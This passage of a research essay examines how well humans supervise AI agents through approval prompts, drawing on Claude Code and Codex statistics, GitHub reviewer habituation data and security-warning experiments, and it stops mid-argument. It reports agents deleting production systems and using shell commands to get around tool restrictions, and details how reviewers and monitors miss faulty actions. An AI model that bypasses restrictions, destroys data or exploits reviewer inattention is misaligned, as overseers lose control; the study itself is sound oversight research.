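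Long also finds an agent's "wall of text" much harder to evaluate than a colleague's short remark. John Allspaw, who answered questions alongside Long, said that responders judge a colleague's claim partly by past experience with that person. An engineer who knows a colleague is usually right about databases can act on one sentence. An approver may have no such history with an agent, or may have learned that it sounds just as confident when it is wrong.

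In the conference slides *AI Agents for Incident Response*, Vladyslav Budichenko states that keeping a human in the loop "doesn't work" because people rubber-stamp the suggestions. The slides include no measurement of this. Budichenko also warns against letting agents take high-risk actions without approval, but that approval would offer little protection if people do rubber-stamp suggestions. An anonymous Amazon engineer similarly complained to Nolan that people rely on AI so much that they "stop reviewing the code altogether".

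Sachin Malhotra, an on-call engineer at Anthropic, describes a better experience in the company's *Claude on call*. An agent investigates failures in Anthropic's system for testing and releasing code, and posts its first analysis a median of 14 minutes after an incident opens. The fix most often arrives as a pull request, a proposed code change that the on-call engineer reviews, merges and deploys. A separate agent, running with Malhotra's own permissions, can automatically turn new features up or down for users. Anthropic sells the product. Its setup kit for other companies starts with a read-only agent.

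A pull request tells the approver more than a command like "terraform destroy" because it shows the exact lines that will change. But somebody still has to read it, and Papapanagiotou and colleagues at Google warn that human code review can't keep pace with the volume of machine-generated code. The reviewer also has to judge the diagnosis behind the change, because a clear, correct-looking change can fix something that didn't cause the incident. Anthropic reliability engineer Alex Palcuie finds that language models excel at reading logs but still struggle to distinguish correlation from causation, according to the summary of a talk, *Can Claude Fix Itself?* (Palcuie, 2026).

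Read-only access removes the risk that an agent acts without permission, but Amazon's retail incident shows that people can still do damage by following bad advice. Read-only access may make engineers think harder, since typing a command takes more effort than clicking Approve, but during an outage they could just paste in whatever the agent suggests.

Grigorev favors limiting which environments an agent can reach. In the Rootly interview, he argues that blocking individual commands is futile because a capable agent will find another way to do the same thing. The file study supports him, with 77 reports in which agents could use shell commands to get around restrictions on their built-in tools. For serious systems, he would give the agent no way to reach production. But he kept his own development and production systems in one AWS account because separating them seemed too much work for one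 person. After the deletion, he barred agents from running Terraform commands and decided to review every plan himself.

### What incident reports leave out

When an approver catches a faulty proposal, there is usually no incident and no report. If an approver catches 60% of faulty proposals, only the other 40% can cause incidents, so someone who read only the incident reports would conclude that the approver never catches any.

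Near misses occasionally become public by chance. David Loker of CodeRabbit, which sells code-review software, told Nolan about AI-written code that looked valid but would have taken down the company's production database if the company hadn't caught it before release. An outage would have left a much clearer public record.

The reports also can't show how much riskier automatic approval is unless one knows how common it is. Let r be the share of reports that involve automatic approval, and s the share of all sessions that run that way. If people are equally likely to report problems from both kinds of session, then

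relative risk = (r / s) ÷ ((1 − r) / (1 − s))

In the file study, r is 80 out of 290, or 28%. If 10% of sessions used automatic approval, those sessions would be about 3.4 times as likely as other sessions to produce a report. If half of sessions used it, they would be about 0.4 times as likely, and automatic approval would look safer than prompting. Cautious users might also reserve automatic approval for harmless tasks, which would distort the comparison even if s were known.

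## What approval logs show about reviewers over time

Approval logs include the harmless approvals and successful refusals that incident reports leave out, but only for actions where the agent stopped to ask. Most of the published data comes from programming. Anthropic has released overall figures for Claude Code, and *Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) followed 400 people who repeatedly reviewed agent-written code.

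### Approvals in Claude Code, March to August 2026

In March, Anthropic reported that users accept 93% of Claude Code's permission prompts, and in August it reported 97%. Unless the company changed how it counts, the share of prompts that users refuse fell from 7% to 3%. Anthropic doesn't explain the difference. Users may have become less careful, or the agent may have made fewer requests worth refusing. The people who still receive prompts may also have changed, because in March Anthropic introduced auto mode, in which a classifier reviews risky actions in the user's place.

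Anthropic reports in *How we contain Claude across products* that approval fatigue appeared within weeks, and that users pay less attention to each prompt the more of them they see. It supports this with the approval rate of roughly 93%, but that is an average over all users, so it can't show that anyone's attention declined. Anthropic did later measure a decline within sessions, in its trial with planted commands, but the subjects were paid testers.

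### What an approval rate can prove

The earlier formula for the approval rate, with p as the faulty share of requests, c as the catch rate and f as the share of sound requests denied, also gives

denial rate = pc + (1 − p)f

The second term can't be negative, so the catch rate is at most the denial rate divided by p. If an audit found that 10% of Claude Code's prompts were faulty, a denial rate of 3% would mean that users catch at most 30% of the faulty ones. If only 1% were faulty, the same denial rate would be consistent with any catch rate from 0 to 100%. An approval rate can show that people are missing faults only when combined with an independent estimate of how many faults there were. Anthropic hasn't published such an estimate for these prompts.

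OpenAI's experience suggests that the number of requests that warrant denial could be very low. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) describes a model that reviews requests by OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, to act outside its sandbox, the restricted area where it can work freely. In an illustrative snapshot of 10,000 actions, 720 needed review and the model denied seven. It approved 99% of the requests, which would look like rubber-stamping in a person, but in tests with synthetic cases the same model denied 90.3% of overeager actions and 99.3% of attacks that used planted instructions.

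If dangerous requests were as rare in Claude Code as in Codex, users who refuse 3% of prompts would be refusing more than safety required. The comparison is loose, since Codex asks for review only at the edge of its sandbox and the snapshot covers use inside OpenAI. A model may also do better on synthetic cases than on real ones. Still, the comparison shows that a very high approval rate is not enough to conclude, as people often do, that a reviewer is inattentive.

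### Why users refuse more plans than commands

Claude Code can also present a plan for approval. Users reject 39% of plans, thirteen times the rate for permission prompts, so a general reluctance to say no can't explain why they approve 97% of those prompts. Anthropic takes the difference as a sign that people scrutinise plans more closely, which is probably part of the explanation. A developer may face dozens or hundreds of permission prompts in a day, often in the middle of other work, and a plan gives them more to think about than a single command.

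But plans may also deserve rejection more often. A user can reject a plan because the agent misunderstood the task or because they prefer another approach. Once they have agreed on the approach, they have less reason to refuse the commands that carry it out. Rejecting a plan can also be an easy way to get a better one. And people who ask for plans may be more careful than average, so the two rates may describe partly different users.

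Perfectly attentive users would produce these figures if 39% of plans and 3% of commands were objectionable. To separate how carefully people review from how good the proposals are, Anthropic would have to show people the same proposed action sometimes within a plan and sometimes as a separate prompt, or have experts judge samples of plans and commands.

The distinction matters for incident fixes because AI Operator submits plans, while Azure SRE Agent submits single actions. Nobody has measured whether engineers refuse plans more often than single actions.

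### Prompts that users have turned off

The 97% covers only the prompts that people saw. By June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule that lets some shell commands run without a prompt. Anthropic reports that 5% allow any shell command and another 43% allow anything run through an interpreter such as Python, which in practice is almost as broad. The share of users with a rule was growing by about one percentage point a week.

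Other users skip the prompts. A quarter of interactive sessions start in a mode that bypasses permission checks, and 62% of users have either used that mode or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands. Trębacz and colleagues found similar habits at OpenAI, where a sizable minority of users allowed every command beginning with "python". One user's settings always allowed Codex to launch another Codex session in YOLO mode.

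These choices can push the approval rate in either direction. Suppose a user sees 1,000 prompts and refuses 30. Anthropic's sandbox reduced the number of prompts by 84%. If it removed only prompts that this user would have approved, 160 prompts and all 30 refusals would remain. The approval rate would drop from 97% to 81%, and the user would seem far more critical despite behaving the same way. The people most tired of prompts are presumably the most likely to turn them off, and their inattention then disappears from the log.

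Experienced users turn off approval prompts more often than new users. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* reports an Anthropic analysis in which new users approved everything automatically in about 20% of sessions, while users with around 750 sessions did so in over 40%. The experienced users also interrupted the agent more, in about 9% of work steps compared with 5% for new users. Anthropic interprets this to mean that experienced users stop checking each step and instead watch for trouble.

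This is a serious alternative to the fatigue explanation, because a person who approves less may still be supervising. But users who distrusted the agent may have stopped using it long before their 750th session, which would make experienced users look more permissive even if no individual became more permissive. Many interruptions also have little to do with catching errors. Users gave missing context or corrections in 32% of cases, and in 17% the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. Watching for trouble would probably not have saved the PocketOS database either.

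### Severe harm in flagged sessions

Anthropic also used its records to compare manual approval with auto mode. It took sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety pipeline had flagged, from accounts that had agreed to let Anthropic use their data. A model graded each session from 0 to 10 on the severity of any harm and on how explicitly the user had asked for the action. Deleting rows from a production database would score 7 for severity. Among the flagged sessions, 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode contained an action that scored 7 or higher for severity and that the user hadn't explicitly requested.

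The difference persisted at every severity level, but there are several reasons not to attribute it to the approvers. First, the percentages are shares of flagged sessions, and Anthropic doesn't report what proportion of each kind of session the pipeline flagged. If the pipeline flagged auto-mode sessions 2.6 times as often as manual ones, severe harm would be equally common in the two kinds of session overall. Auto mode lets the agent work for longer, so those sessions might well contain more to flag.

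Users also chose their own mode. In March, Anthropic had warned that auto mode could not replace careful human review of high-stakes infrastructure. Anyone who followed that advice would have kept manual approval for production systems, where a severe accident is most likely. The comparison could then make manual approval look more dangerous than it is, because people used it for riskier work.

Even in a manual session, a harmful command may have run without anyone reviewing it. If a user has a rule that allows every Python command, manual mode runs those commands without asking, while auto mode ignores such rules and sends the commands to its classifier. Part of the gap could therefore come from prompts that users had turned off. The grading would also presumably count a risky deletion as unrequested harm if the user deliberately approved it but hadn't asked for it.

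Anthropic doesn't give the number of sessions, so outsiders can't calculate the margin of error. The comparison is good evidence that manual approval in practice lets some severe harm through. It is much weaker evidence that a classifier would have done better on the same work, and it doesn't isolate the effect of fatigue.

### 400 reviewers of agents' pull requests

Yu and colleagues could follow the same reviewers over time, which Anthropic's overall figures don't allow. They used a public dataset of pull requests that agents had submitted to GitHub projects with at least 100 stars, and selected the 400 people who had each reviewed at least ten. These people contributed 11,429 reviews over seven months in 2025, with a median of 17 each.

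On GitHub, a reviewer can approve a change, request changes, or comment without doing either. The table orders reviews by how many the reviewer had already done, and compares the earliest tenth with the latest tenth. The comment-only row is what remains after subtracting the other two outcomes.

| | Earliest tenth | Latest tenth |
|---|---|---|
| Approved | 27.9% | 42.4% |
| Changes requested | 11.2% | 5.6% |
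| Comment only | 60.9% | 52.0% |
| Inline comments per review | 1.01 | 0.79 |
| Words of comment per review | 18.6 | 13.5 |

The approval rate rose by 14.5 percentage points, and inline comments, which reviewers attach to particular lines of code, fell by 22%. Most of the rise in approvals came from a drop in comment-only reviews, and 5.6 points came from a drop in requests for changes. Even in the latest tenth, most reviews weren't approvals. Of the 400 reviewers, five approved every pull request they reviewed and 52 approved none.

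The 14.5-point difference may exaggerate how much a typical reviewer changed. If the tenths are based on the raw count of earlier reviews, the last tenth comes mostly from the people who reviewed the most, and they may have been more lenient from the start. Yu and colleagues avoided this problem by also comparing the early and late halves of each reviewer's record. In that comparison, approval rose from 30.1% to 36.8%, a difference too consistent to be due to chance. About half of the reviewers became more approving, 28% became less so, and the rest didn't change.

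The paper reports that requests for changes fell from 11.2% in the early half to 5.6% in the late half, but those figures are for the first and last tenths. Averaging the tenths within each half gives roughly 8.9% and 6.7%, so the typical decline was probably much smaller.

Median latency, from the opening of the pull request to the review, rose from 3.9 hours in the early half to 13.5 in the late half. This measure includes the time a request spent waiting, and a reviewer could leave one overnight and then read it for ten seconds. The increase therefore doesn't rule out reflexive approval, even though approving by reflex might be expected to make reviewers faster.

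### Habituation, trust, better code or backlog

Yu and colleagues favour the explanation that reviewers became habituated as their workload grew. They also consider whether reviewers had learned to trust the agents for good reason and whether a backlog slowed their decisions, and they acknowledge that the agents' code may have improved. Their controls partly address these possibilities.

The researchers first checked whether reviewers had become more lenient about all code. In the same projects, reviewers approved 37.8% of human-written pull requests in January 2025, compared with 30.7% of those from agents. By June, the approval rate for agents' pull requests was ten percentage points higher than for human ones, because approval of human work had fallen. General leniency is therefore an unlikely cause. But approval rates would have changed in the same way without any habituation if developers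 had begun giving agents the easy jobs and keeping the hard ones.

The size of agents' pull requests stayed flat. This is only partial evidence against a shift to simpler work, because a twenty-line change can be trivial or risky.

The researchers fitted a regression for each of 343 reviewers, predicting approval from both the number of previous reviews and the date, to separate the effect of experience from that of time. Approval rose with experience for 65% of reviewers, but with later dates for only 46%. This fits an effect of experience better than a steady improvement in the agents. The evidence isn't decisive, because experience and date increase together for each reviewer, and 17 reviews are too few to separate their effects well.

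Reviewers who had dealt with several agents became more approving of Copilot, Devin and Codex by similar amounts, between 8.7 and 9.8 points. If only one agent had improved, its approval rate should have risen more than the others'. However, all the agents received updates during 2025, so they could have improved together. In the full group of reviewers, the rise was clear only for Copilot, at 9.1 points. For Devin, Codex and Cursor, the margin of error included no change.

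The argument that reviewers became habituated, rather than justifiably more trusting, depends mostly on their comments. Yu and colleagues reason that a reviewer who had rationally come to trust an agent would approve more often but inspect just as closely. Reviewers instead commented less, and the drop was largest among those whose approval rates rose most.

Comments are a doubtful measure of inspection, though, because a reviewer who finds nothing wrong has little to write, however closely they looked. The share of reviews that weren't approvals fell from 72.1% to 57.6%. If approvals had no inline comments and other reviews averaged as many as before, that shift alone would have reduced comments by 20%, nearly all of the observed 22% drop. This is an extreme case, since some approvals surely include comments, but better code could have produced much of the pattern.

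It is also debatable whether rational trust requires constant inspection. A reviewer who has checked fifty changes from an agent and found few problems has a reason to spend less time on the next one. Whether that is good judgement or habituation depends on how many faults get through as a result. Yu and colleagues did not measure code quality.

A backlog could explain the longer waits, but the study found almost no relationship between how long a pull request waited and whether the reviewer approved it. Later rounds of review could also lengthen the median wait, if a reviewer comments on a change one day and returns to it the next.

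The study is good evidence that people approve more of an agent's code as they gain experience with it. This change would be dangerous if they also missed more faults, but the study doesn't establish whether they do.

### What carries over to incident fixes

These findings apply most directly to agents that submit their fixes as pull requests, as in the Anthropic on-call team's system. Reviewers there see the same kind of change and have the same choices, although usually while a failure is ongoing. A drift that takes months on GitHub might also happen sooner in operations, where the example team with 400 proposals a month would receive 17 in less than two days.

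Fatigue would be harder to detect at a gate with only Approve and Deny. Yu and colleagues could observe a rise of several points because their reviewers started at around 30%. In the example team, the approval rate would rise by only two points even if the catch rate fell to zero, so anyone watching the approval rate for signs of fatigue could miss the problem.

Approval times are also hard to interpret, because a fast approval during an outage could come from urgency, familiarity or carelessness. Zhao and colleagues list low review time and weak inspection of evidence as signs of automation bias. To measure these, the software would have to record when the engineer opened the proposal and which graphs or logs they looked at. The time between the alert and the approval overstates review time because it also includes waking up and finding a laptop.

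Unlike Yu and colleagues, operations teams can see how each fix turned out. Matching those results to the approvals would show whether approvers let more bad fixes through as they gained experience. It would still miss wrongly denied proposals, since nobody would find out whether they would have worked.

### No public approval log for operations agents

No vendor appears to have published such a log, or even an approval, denial or override rate for incident fixes. The data must exist in some form, because the products record who approved what.

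Microsoft's *Try Azure SRE Agent with no always-on charges* (2026) reports that the agent has processed more than 1.5 million incidents across over 3,000 internal services and resolved "up to 50%" of them without human intervention. The incidents it resolved alone had no approver, and the post doesn't report how often engineers refused a fix in the others. AbdulAziz (2026), in *How we build and use Azure SRE Agent with agentic workflows*, reports that 89% of responses to the agent's root-cause analyses from engineers on the Azure Container Apps team were positive. That figure doesn't measure approval of fixes, because an engineer can like a diagnosis and still reject the fix, or approve a fix without having read the diagnosis.

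Google's AI Operator has worked on thousands of incidents, and Papapanagiotou and colleagues state that the company stores a trace of every run. They don't report how often engineers accept AI Operator's proposals for critical operations. In a controlled comparison of incidents with and without an AI-generated hypothesis about the cause, Google found that the hypothesis cut the time to mitigation by 10%. Besides counting acceptances, Google could probably run a similar comparison that varies what the approver sees.

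The research literature doesn't show how reviewers' approval of fixes changes over time. In the closest study in Zhao and colleagues' audit, 20 on-call engineers tried an assistant called Nissist on five incidents. Nissist carries out the steps its software supports and passes the rest to the engineer, so the study didn't test approval of each fix, and five incidents would be too few to reveal a change over time.

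A Microsoft outage assistant comes closer to producing an override log. *ActionNex* (Lin, Zhang et al., 2026) describes the system, which has been piloted in production. It recommends the next action during a cloud outage and treats the actions people then take as implicit feedback. Comparing its recommendations with those actions would show which recommendations engineers followed and which they ignored. But the system gets the same feedback when an engineer follows a bad recommendation without checking it as when an engineer verifies a good one and follows it. Unless Microsoft also checks the results, the system could learn to treat bad recommendations as good ones.

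## Experiments on repeated prompts and warnings

Experiments can separate the effect of repetition from changes in the agents, the tasks or the reviewers, which approval logs can't do. Researchers show people the same kind of prompt many times, then change something they ought to notice. Most of these experiments use computer security warnings. Like an approval prompt, a security warning interrupts someone who is trying to do something else, describes a risk and usually goes away after a click or two.

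### Habituation, tiredness and crying wolf

An engineer who barely looks at the fortieth proposal of the week may be habituated to the prompt, tired, or convinced that the prompts never matter. These causes need different remedies, but the log would look the same for each.

Habituation is a response to one stimulus. In *Tuning Out Security Warnings* (2018), Vance, Jenkins and colleagues explain that people unconsciously form a mental model of a warning they see and pay less attention to later warnings that match it. Attention returns, at least partly, after a period without the warning or when the warning looks new. Tiredness lowers the response to everything, including new stimuli, so it calls for rest or a handover rather than a redesigned prompt.

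The cry-wolf effect is learned distrust. People ignore a warning because the danger it warned of has never occurred. They may be right that the warning is unreliable. Changing its colour won't restore their trust, but reducing false alarms might.

At an approval gate, the cry-wolf effect is unusual because the engineer ignores the prompt out of trust in the agent. A request for approval is in effect a warning that the action could be harmful. In the example team with 400 proposals a month, 98% of these warnings are false alarms. If the team could automatically approve 300 sound proposals and no faulty ones, the remaining 100 would include all eight faulty proposals, so 8% of requests would deserve denial instead of 2%.

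### Five days in a brain scanner

Vance and colleagues scanned the brains of 15 people and tracked their eye movements for about half an hour a day on five consecutive days. Each day, the participants saw 40 security warnings four times each, mixed with pictures of ordinary software, and rated how severe each one was. Half of the warnings always looked the same, while the rest changed between four versions, which added a symbol, a red background, a jiggle or a zoom.

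Twenty of the software pictures were new each day. A tired participant would have responded less to these as well, so the researchers could separate habituation from tiredness by comparing responses to new and repeated pictures.

Activity in the brain's visual processing areas declined as the warnings recurred, and participants' eyes stopped at fewer points on the image, from an average of 9.1 on the first day to 7.35 on the fifth. Attention partly recovered overnight. By the paper's estimates, participants lost about 0.76 of a stop over a day's four viewings and regained 0.37, roughly half, by the next session. Someone who sees the same prompt every day will therefore start each day a little less attentive than the last.

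Changing the warning's appearance had a modest benefit, slowing the decline in eye movements by about a third within a day and a fifth across the week. The scans can't show whether people who look less at a warning are less likely to obey it, since someone might recognise a familiar warning at a glance and still respond correctly.

### Three weeks of app permissions

The researchers ran a field experiment with 102 students, who used their own phones. Each weekday for three weeks, the students installed and ranked three apps from an app store that the researchers secretly controlled. Before each download, a warning listed the permissions the app requested. The students had passed a quiz on four permissions they must refuse, including charging purchases to their credit card and deleting their photos.

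At the start, students refused 87% of the apps that asked for a forbidden permission. After three weeks, those whose warning always looked the same refused 55%, and those whose warning kept changing refused 76%.

This happened even though warnings averaged fewer than five a day. Forbidden permissions appeared in 37% of the warnings, so the students weren't missing them because they were rare. In the group with the unchanging design, the list of permissions still changed from app to app. An operations agent's proposals also present new content in the same layout each time, so the changing content may not be enough to hold an engineer's attention.

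Nothing bad happened to students who installed a forbidden app, so they might have learned that they could safely ignore the warnings. Vance and colleagues acknowledge this, but point out that it was true of both groups. It therefore doesn't explain the 21-point difference between them, which is good evidence that a warning's appearance matters. Habituation, distrust of the warnings or boredom with a daily chore could all have contributed to the 11-point drop in the group whose warning changed.

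The benefit of varied appearance lasted all three weeks, but the researchers had 16 versions and rotated them every four days to keep them novel. An on-call team would use its approval prompt for years and presumably get used to any fixed set of designs.

*The Fog of Warnings* reports three experiments on how habituation to ordinary notifications weakens people's response to security warnings, even when they can consciously tell the two apart. Making the warnings look or work differently from the notifications reduced the effect. This is an argument against Azure SRE Agent's uniform Approve and Deny buttons, since an engineer who has approved thirty harmless scaling changes may be just as inattentive to a change that could lose data.

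### What 25 million browser warnings show

Volunteers may behave differently because they know they are in a study. *Alice in Warningland* (Akhawe and Felt, 2013) instead measured how Chrome and Firefox users responded to about 25 million real warnings in May and June 2013. The table shows the share of warnings that users clicked through to reach the website.

| Type of warning | Firefox | Chrome |
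|---|---|---|
| Malware | 7.2% | 23.2% |
| Phishing | 9.1% | 18.0% |
| SSL (the browser can't verify the site's identity) | 33.0% | 70.2% |

In both browsers, people ignored SSL warnings at least three times as often as malware or phishing warnings. This fits the cry-wolf effect, because malware and phishing warnings are almost never wrong, while many SSL warnings come from legitimate but badly configured websites. But the warnings also describe different dangers, and some people who clicked through an SSL warning were right to do so.

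The 37-point gap between the browsers' SSL warnings suggests that design has a large effect, if design includes more than the warning's appearance. Firefox showed a picture of a policeman and required three clicks, while Chrome required one. Akhawe and Felt doubt that the extra clicks mattered much, because 84% of those who made the first two also made the third. People also bypassed Chrome's malware and phishing warnings more often than Firefox's, even though Chrome's required more clicks.

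Chrome and Firefox also differed in which warnings they showed. For some important websites, such as PayPal, Chrome blocked access without offering a choice. This removed cases in which users would probably have been careful, and could account for up to 15 points of the gap in click-through rates. Firefox also remembered a decision to proceed, while Chrome asked again on every visit. If someone turned back from one suspicious site and visited a second one nine times, Firefox would record a click-through rate of 50% and Chrome 90%. Approval rates for coding agents have the same weakness, because they depend on which prompts the user has turned off.

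Technical skill doesn't seem to stop people from clicking through warnings. Users of Firefox's nightly test version, who are probably more technical than average, clicked through 25.9% of phishing warnings, almost three times the rate for the standard version. For malware warnings, the two groups clicked through at similar rates. Engineers may be more confident that they can deal with the consequences, which could be a problem when they review fixes proposed by AI agents.

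Other evidence counts against treating habituation as the main explanation. *An Experience Sampling Study of User Reactions to Browser Warnings in the Field* (Reeder, Felt and colleagues, 2018) surveyed more than 6,000 Chrome and Firefox users about real warnings they had just seen. The reasons they gave varied with the context, and no single failure such as habituation dominated. Vance and colleagues point out that self-reports are a poor way to detect habituation because people don't notice it happening. Still, if users can give sensible reasons for ignoring a warning, a more eye-catching warning won't necessarily change what they do.

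### Making people handle the text

A prompt can also force people to deal with its most important line before they can proceed. In *Your Attention Please*, Bravo-Lillo, Cranor and colleagues (2013) tested several ways of doing this.

In their habituation experiment, 872 paid participants answered as many pop-ups as they could, and at first only the Yes button worked. One line in each pop-up counted how many they had dismissed. After two and a half minutes, or after 22 pop-ups in some groups, that line changed to an instruction to press No and finish early. The table shows how many people pressed No the first time they saw the instruction.

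| Design of the pop-up | Pressed No at once |
|---|---|
| Plain | 14% |
| Line in yellow on black | 15% |
| Animated highlight and five-second delay | 59% |
| Must swipe the mouse across the line | 58% |
| Must type out the line | 73% |

In the plain group, 61% never pressed No. Some people who had to swipe or type may have tried No just to avoid doing so, which would exaggerate the benefit of those designs.

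Yellow-on-black highlighting worked well on people seeing it for the first time, but made almost no difference to people who had seen it over and over. In a separate experiment, the researchers offered people a software download from "Miicr0s0ft Corporation". With a plain dialog, 61% installed it, compared with 63% when the name was spelled correctly. Highlighting the publisher in yellow on black cut installations of the fake to 39%. A red banner on risky proposals could therefore easily do well in a short trial and then stop working.

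Typing had the largest effect after repetition, but it has limits. Of 96 people who had to type the fake publisher's name, 31 installed the software anyway. Of those 31, 23 could later pick out the misspelled name from a list, so they had read it before installing. An engineer who has to type a database's name before deleting it will at least know which database it is, but may not know what depends on it.

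What people type also matters. In these experiments, they copied the line that could change. Terraform's usual confirmation asks for the word "yes" every time, which a person can type without reading anything. The experiments provide no evidence that this kind of confirmation works.

### How much a delay adds

None of these experiments tested a delay by itself. The five-second wait came with an animation that drew a highlight towards the important line, so the animation may account for much of the benefit.

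Bravo-Lillo and colleagues tested whether a longer wait helps. They showed people a game that asked for extra access to their computer, either to store a cookie or to read all their files. With a five-second delay, 27% allowed access to all files and 36% allowed the cookie. With ten seconds, the figures were 19% and 24%. The longer delay put people off the harmless request about as much as the dangerous one, so it didn't make them noticeably better at telling the two apart. Each group had fewer than 40 people, so the study could have missed a small benefit.

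A five-second delay is trivial even during an outage. It would be far worse if the prompt irritated an engineer into giving up on correct fixes.

### Whether the effect survives repetition

The 2013 experiment compared designs only after heavy repetition, so it couldn't show how much attention people had lost. In *Harder to Ignore?* (2014), Bravo-Lillo, Cranor and colleagues repeated the experiment with different numbers of pop-ups before the change. Repetition cut the share of people who noticed the change in a plain pop-up to about a third, but it made no difference with the two designs that forced people to interact with the line.

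In *Replication* (2019), Busse, Fahl and colleagues then reran part of the experiment with the same software. The table shows the share of participants in each study who noticed the change immediately.

| Pop-ups seen before the change | Plain, original | Plain, replication | Swipe, original | Swipe, replication |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 47% | 28% | 58% | 55% |
| 3 | 40% | 22% | 58% | 44% |
| 20 | 21% | 15% | 55% | 37% |

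Swiping still worked better than the plain pop-up in the replication, but it no longer resisted habituation. The median response time for swiping fell from 32 seconds on the first pop-up to under five seconds on the twentieth. Part of that drop came from people learning how to swipe, but once they can swipe without thinking, they can also do it without reading the pop-up.

In the replication, 72% of people missed the change in the plain pop-up after seeing only one earlier pop-up, and 85% missed it after seeing twenty. Most of the inattention was there from the start. A team that blames fatigue for all its poor reviews could cut its prompts to a handful and still get many poor reviews.

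Unlike an on-call engineer, these participants had little reason to care. Busse and colleagues tested the effect of stakes in a larger experiment with 1,236 people. Some earned 2.5 or 10 cents for each properly signed message they opened, up to 50 cents, and believed they would lose the whole bonus if they opened one from an unknown signer. They made wrong choices less often than people who had no bonus, by 12 percentage points with the smaller payment and 14 with the larger. The prospect of causing an outage might reduce errors more than the prospect of losing 50 cents did, although the pressure to end an existing outage has the opposite effect.

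With the plain design, the share of wrong choices was 16 percentage points higher among participants who had seen twenty messages beforehand than among those who had seen only one. Swiping removed nearly all of that increase, which is a more encouraging result than the replication's. However, the twenty-message group also saw bad messages much less often during the test, so the 16 points combine the effects of repetition and rarity.

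### Fewer prompts and limits on paging

People most often suggest sending fewer prompts, and the table gives a rough idea of how much that helps. With the plain design, people who had seen one pop-up noticed the change more often than people who had seen twenty, by 26 points in the original study and 13 in the replication. Requiring people to swipe helped at least as much after twenty exposures, by 34 and 22 points respectively. Unlike swiping, sending fewer prompts also saves time.

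One way to reduce prompts is to remember earlier answers. In *A Week to Remember*, Weinberger and Felt examine how long a browser should remember that someone dismissed a warning. They found four different policies among eight major browsers, and argue that repeating a warning the user believes is false undermines trust in the browser. AWS's reusable approvals, which last up to four hours, address the same problem for agents. But relying on an old approval is riskier for an agent than for a browser, because a failing service can change within minutes, while a website that was safe an hour ago is usually still safe.

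Operations teams already limit how often they interrupt people. Google's limit of two incidents per 12-hour shift is based on working time, not on any measurement of attention. An agent that does most of the investigation weakens the reason for that limit. If each incident took an engineer half an hour, the limit would rise to 24 per shift by the same calculation, and each incident would have at least one proposal to approve.

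The students in the field experiment became less careful even though they saw fewer than five warnings a day. Each saw about 71 over three weeks, and the example team's agent would reach that total in under six days. If several engineers share the rota, each sees fewer proposals and gets days off when attention can partly recover. A limit meant to protect attention should therefore count the prompts each person receives rather than incidents, because one incident can produce several prompts. None of these experiments establishes what the limit should be.

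### When the prompt is the task

A security warning usually gets in the way of what the user wants to do. Someone trying to read a website has no interest in its certificate. An on-call engineer, however, wants to repair the service, so reading a proposed fix is part of the job. The engineer also knows the system and will probably have to deal with the consequences of a bad fix. For these reasons, engineers may well miss less than the participants in these experiments did.

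The difference is easy to overstate. In the pop-up experiments, answering pop-ups was the whole task, and people still stopped reading them because the instructions rewarded speed. Engineers are also under pressure to act quickly during an outage. Once an agent has done the investigation, the engineer's remaining task can shrink to restoring the service, and clicking Approve is the quickest way to do that. The engineer can then come to see the proposal much as people see a browser warning, as something to get past.

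Judging an incident fix is also harder than the tasks in any of these experiments. Participants had to notice a changed line, a misspelled name or a permission from a list of four, and anyone who read the text could get the answer right. A faulty proposal may contain no visibly wrong word. An engineer could have typed out every line of the proposal to restart prod-api without learning what was filling the memory.

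## Experiments on rare errors from a usually reliable machine

More than a third of the warnings in the app-permission experiment called for a refusal, compared with only about one in fifty of the example team's proposals. Psychologists have tested how such rarity affects people by varying how often a target appears in an otherwise identical task. They have also tested how people supervise a machine that is nearly always right.

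### Finding tools in cluttered pictures

In 2005, Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner reported the low-prevalence effect, in which people miss a larger share of targets when fewer cases contain one. Volunteers looked at pictures somewhat like airport X-rays and pressed one of two keys to report whether they saw a tool among the objects. They missed 7% of the tools when half the pictures contained one, and 30% when only 1% did.

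Volunteers could look at each picture for as long as they liked, so lack of time doesn't explain the difference. *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* (Wolfe, 2016) points out that they also raised fewer false alarms when tools were rare. Both changes would follow if the volunteers had become more inclined to answer "no tool".

Wolfe and Van Wert (2010), in *Varying target prevalence reveals two dissociable decision criteria in visual search*, attribute the effect to separate changes in the decision criterion, which is the amount of evidence a person needs before calling something a target, and the quitting threshold, which is how long a person searches before giving up. An engineer with a strict criterion for denial may notice that a restart would affect the main database and decide it is probably fine. An engineer who quits early may never scroll as far as the server's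 name.

Eye-tracking studies support both explanations. *Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats* reports that when targets are rare, searchers look at fewer objects and are more likely to dismiss a target they do look at. However, *Activation thresholds, not quitting thresholds, account for the low prevalence effect* disputes the early-quitting explanation for moving displays.

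A newer proposal is that people miss rare targets because their minds wander. In *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering* (2026), Dewis, Hout and colleagues had 60 people search for a T among Ls. The T appeared in 10% of the displays for some participants and 50% for others, and the researchers repeatedly asked them whether they had been thinking about the task. In most of the analyses, mind wandering accounted for most of the low-prevalence effect. It can hardly explain the whole effect, because people whose minds wandered took longer to answer "absent", whereas people searching for rare targets gave that answer faster.

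### The best threshold for denying a proposal

Signal detection theory separates how well people can tell two things apart from how willing they are to give each answer. In a signal detection model of an approval gate, every proposal arouses some suspicion in the approver. Faulty proposals arouse more on average, but some good fixes arouse more than some faulty ones, so any threshold for denial lets some faults through or blocks some good fixes.

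The likelihood ratio expresses the strength of the evidence. It is the probability of seeing this evidence if the proposal is faulty, divided by the probability of seeing it if the proposal is sound. An approver who wants to keep the expected cost of errors as low as possible should deny a proposal when the ratio exceeds

β = ((1 − p) / p) × (cost of denying a sound proposal / cost of approving a faulty one)

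where p is the share of proposals that are faulty. If the two errors are equally costly, β is 1 when half the proposals are faulty and 49 when 2% are. In the second case, the evidence has to be 49 times as likely under a fault before a denial makes sense.

To turn this into error rates, we assume that the approver's suspicion follows two bell curves of equal width, one for sound proposals and one for faulty ones. The distance between their centres, in standard deviations, is the approver's sensitivity, d′. The best threshold is d′/2 + ln(β)/d′ standard deviations above the centre for sound proposals. The table shows how an ideal approver with a d′ of 2 would perform.

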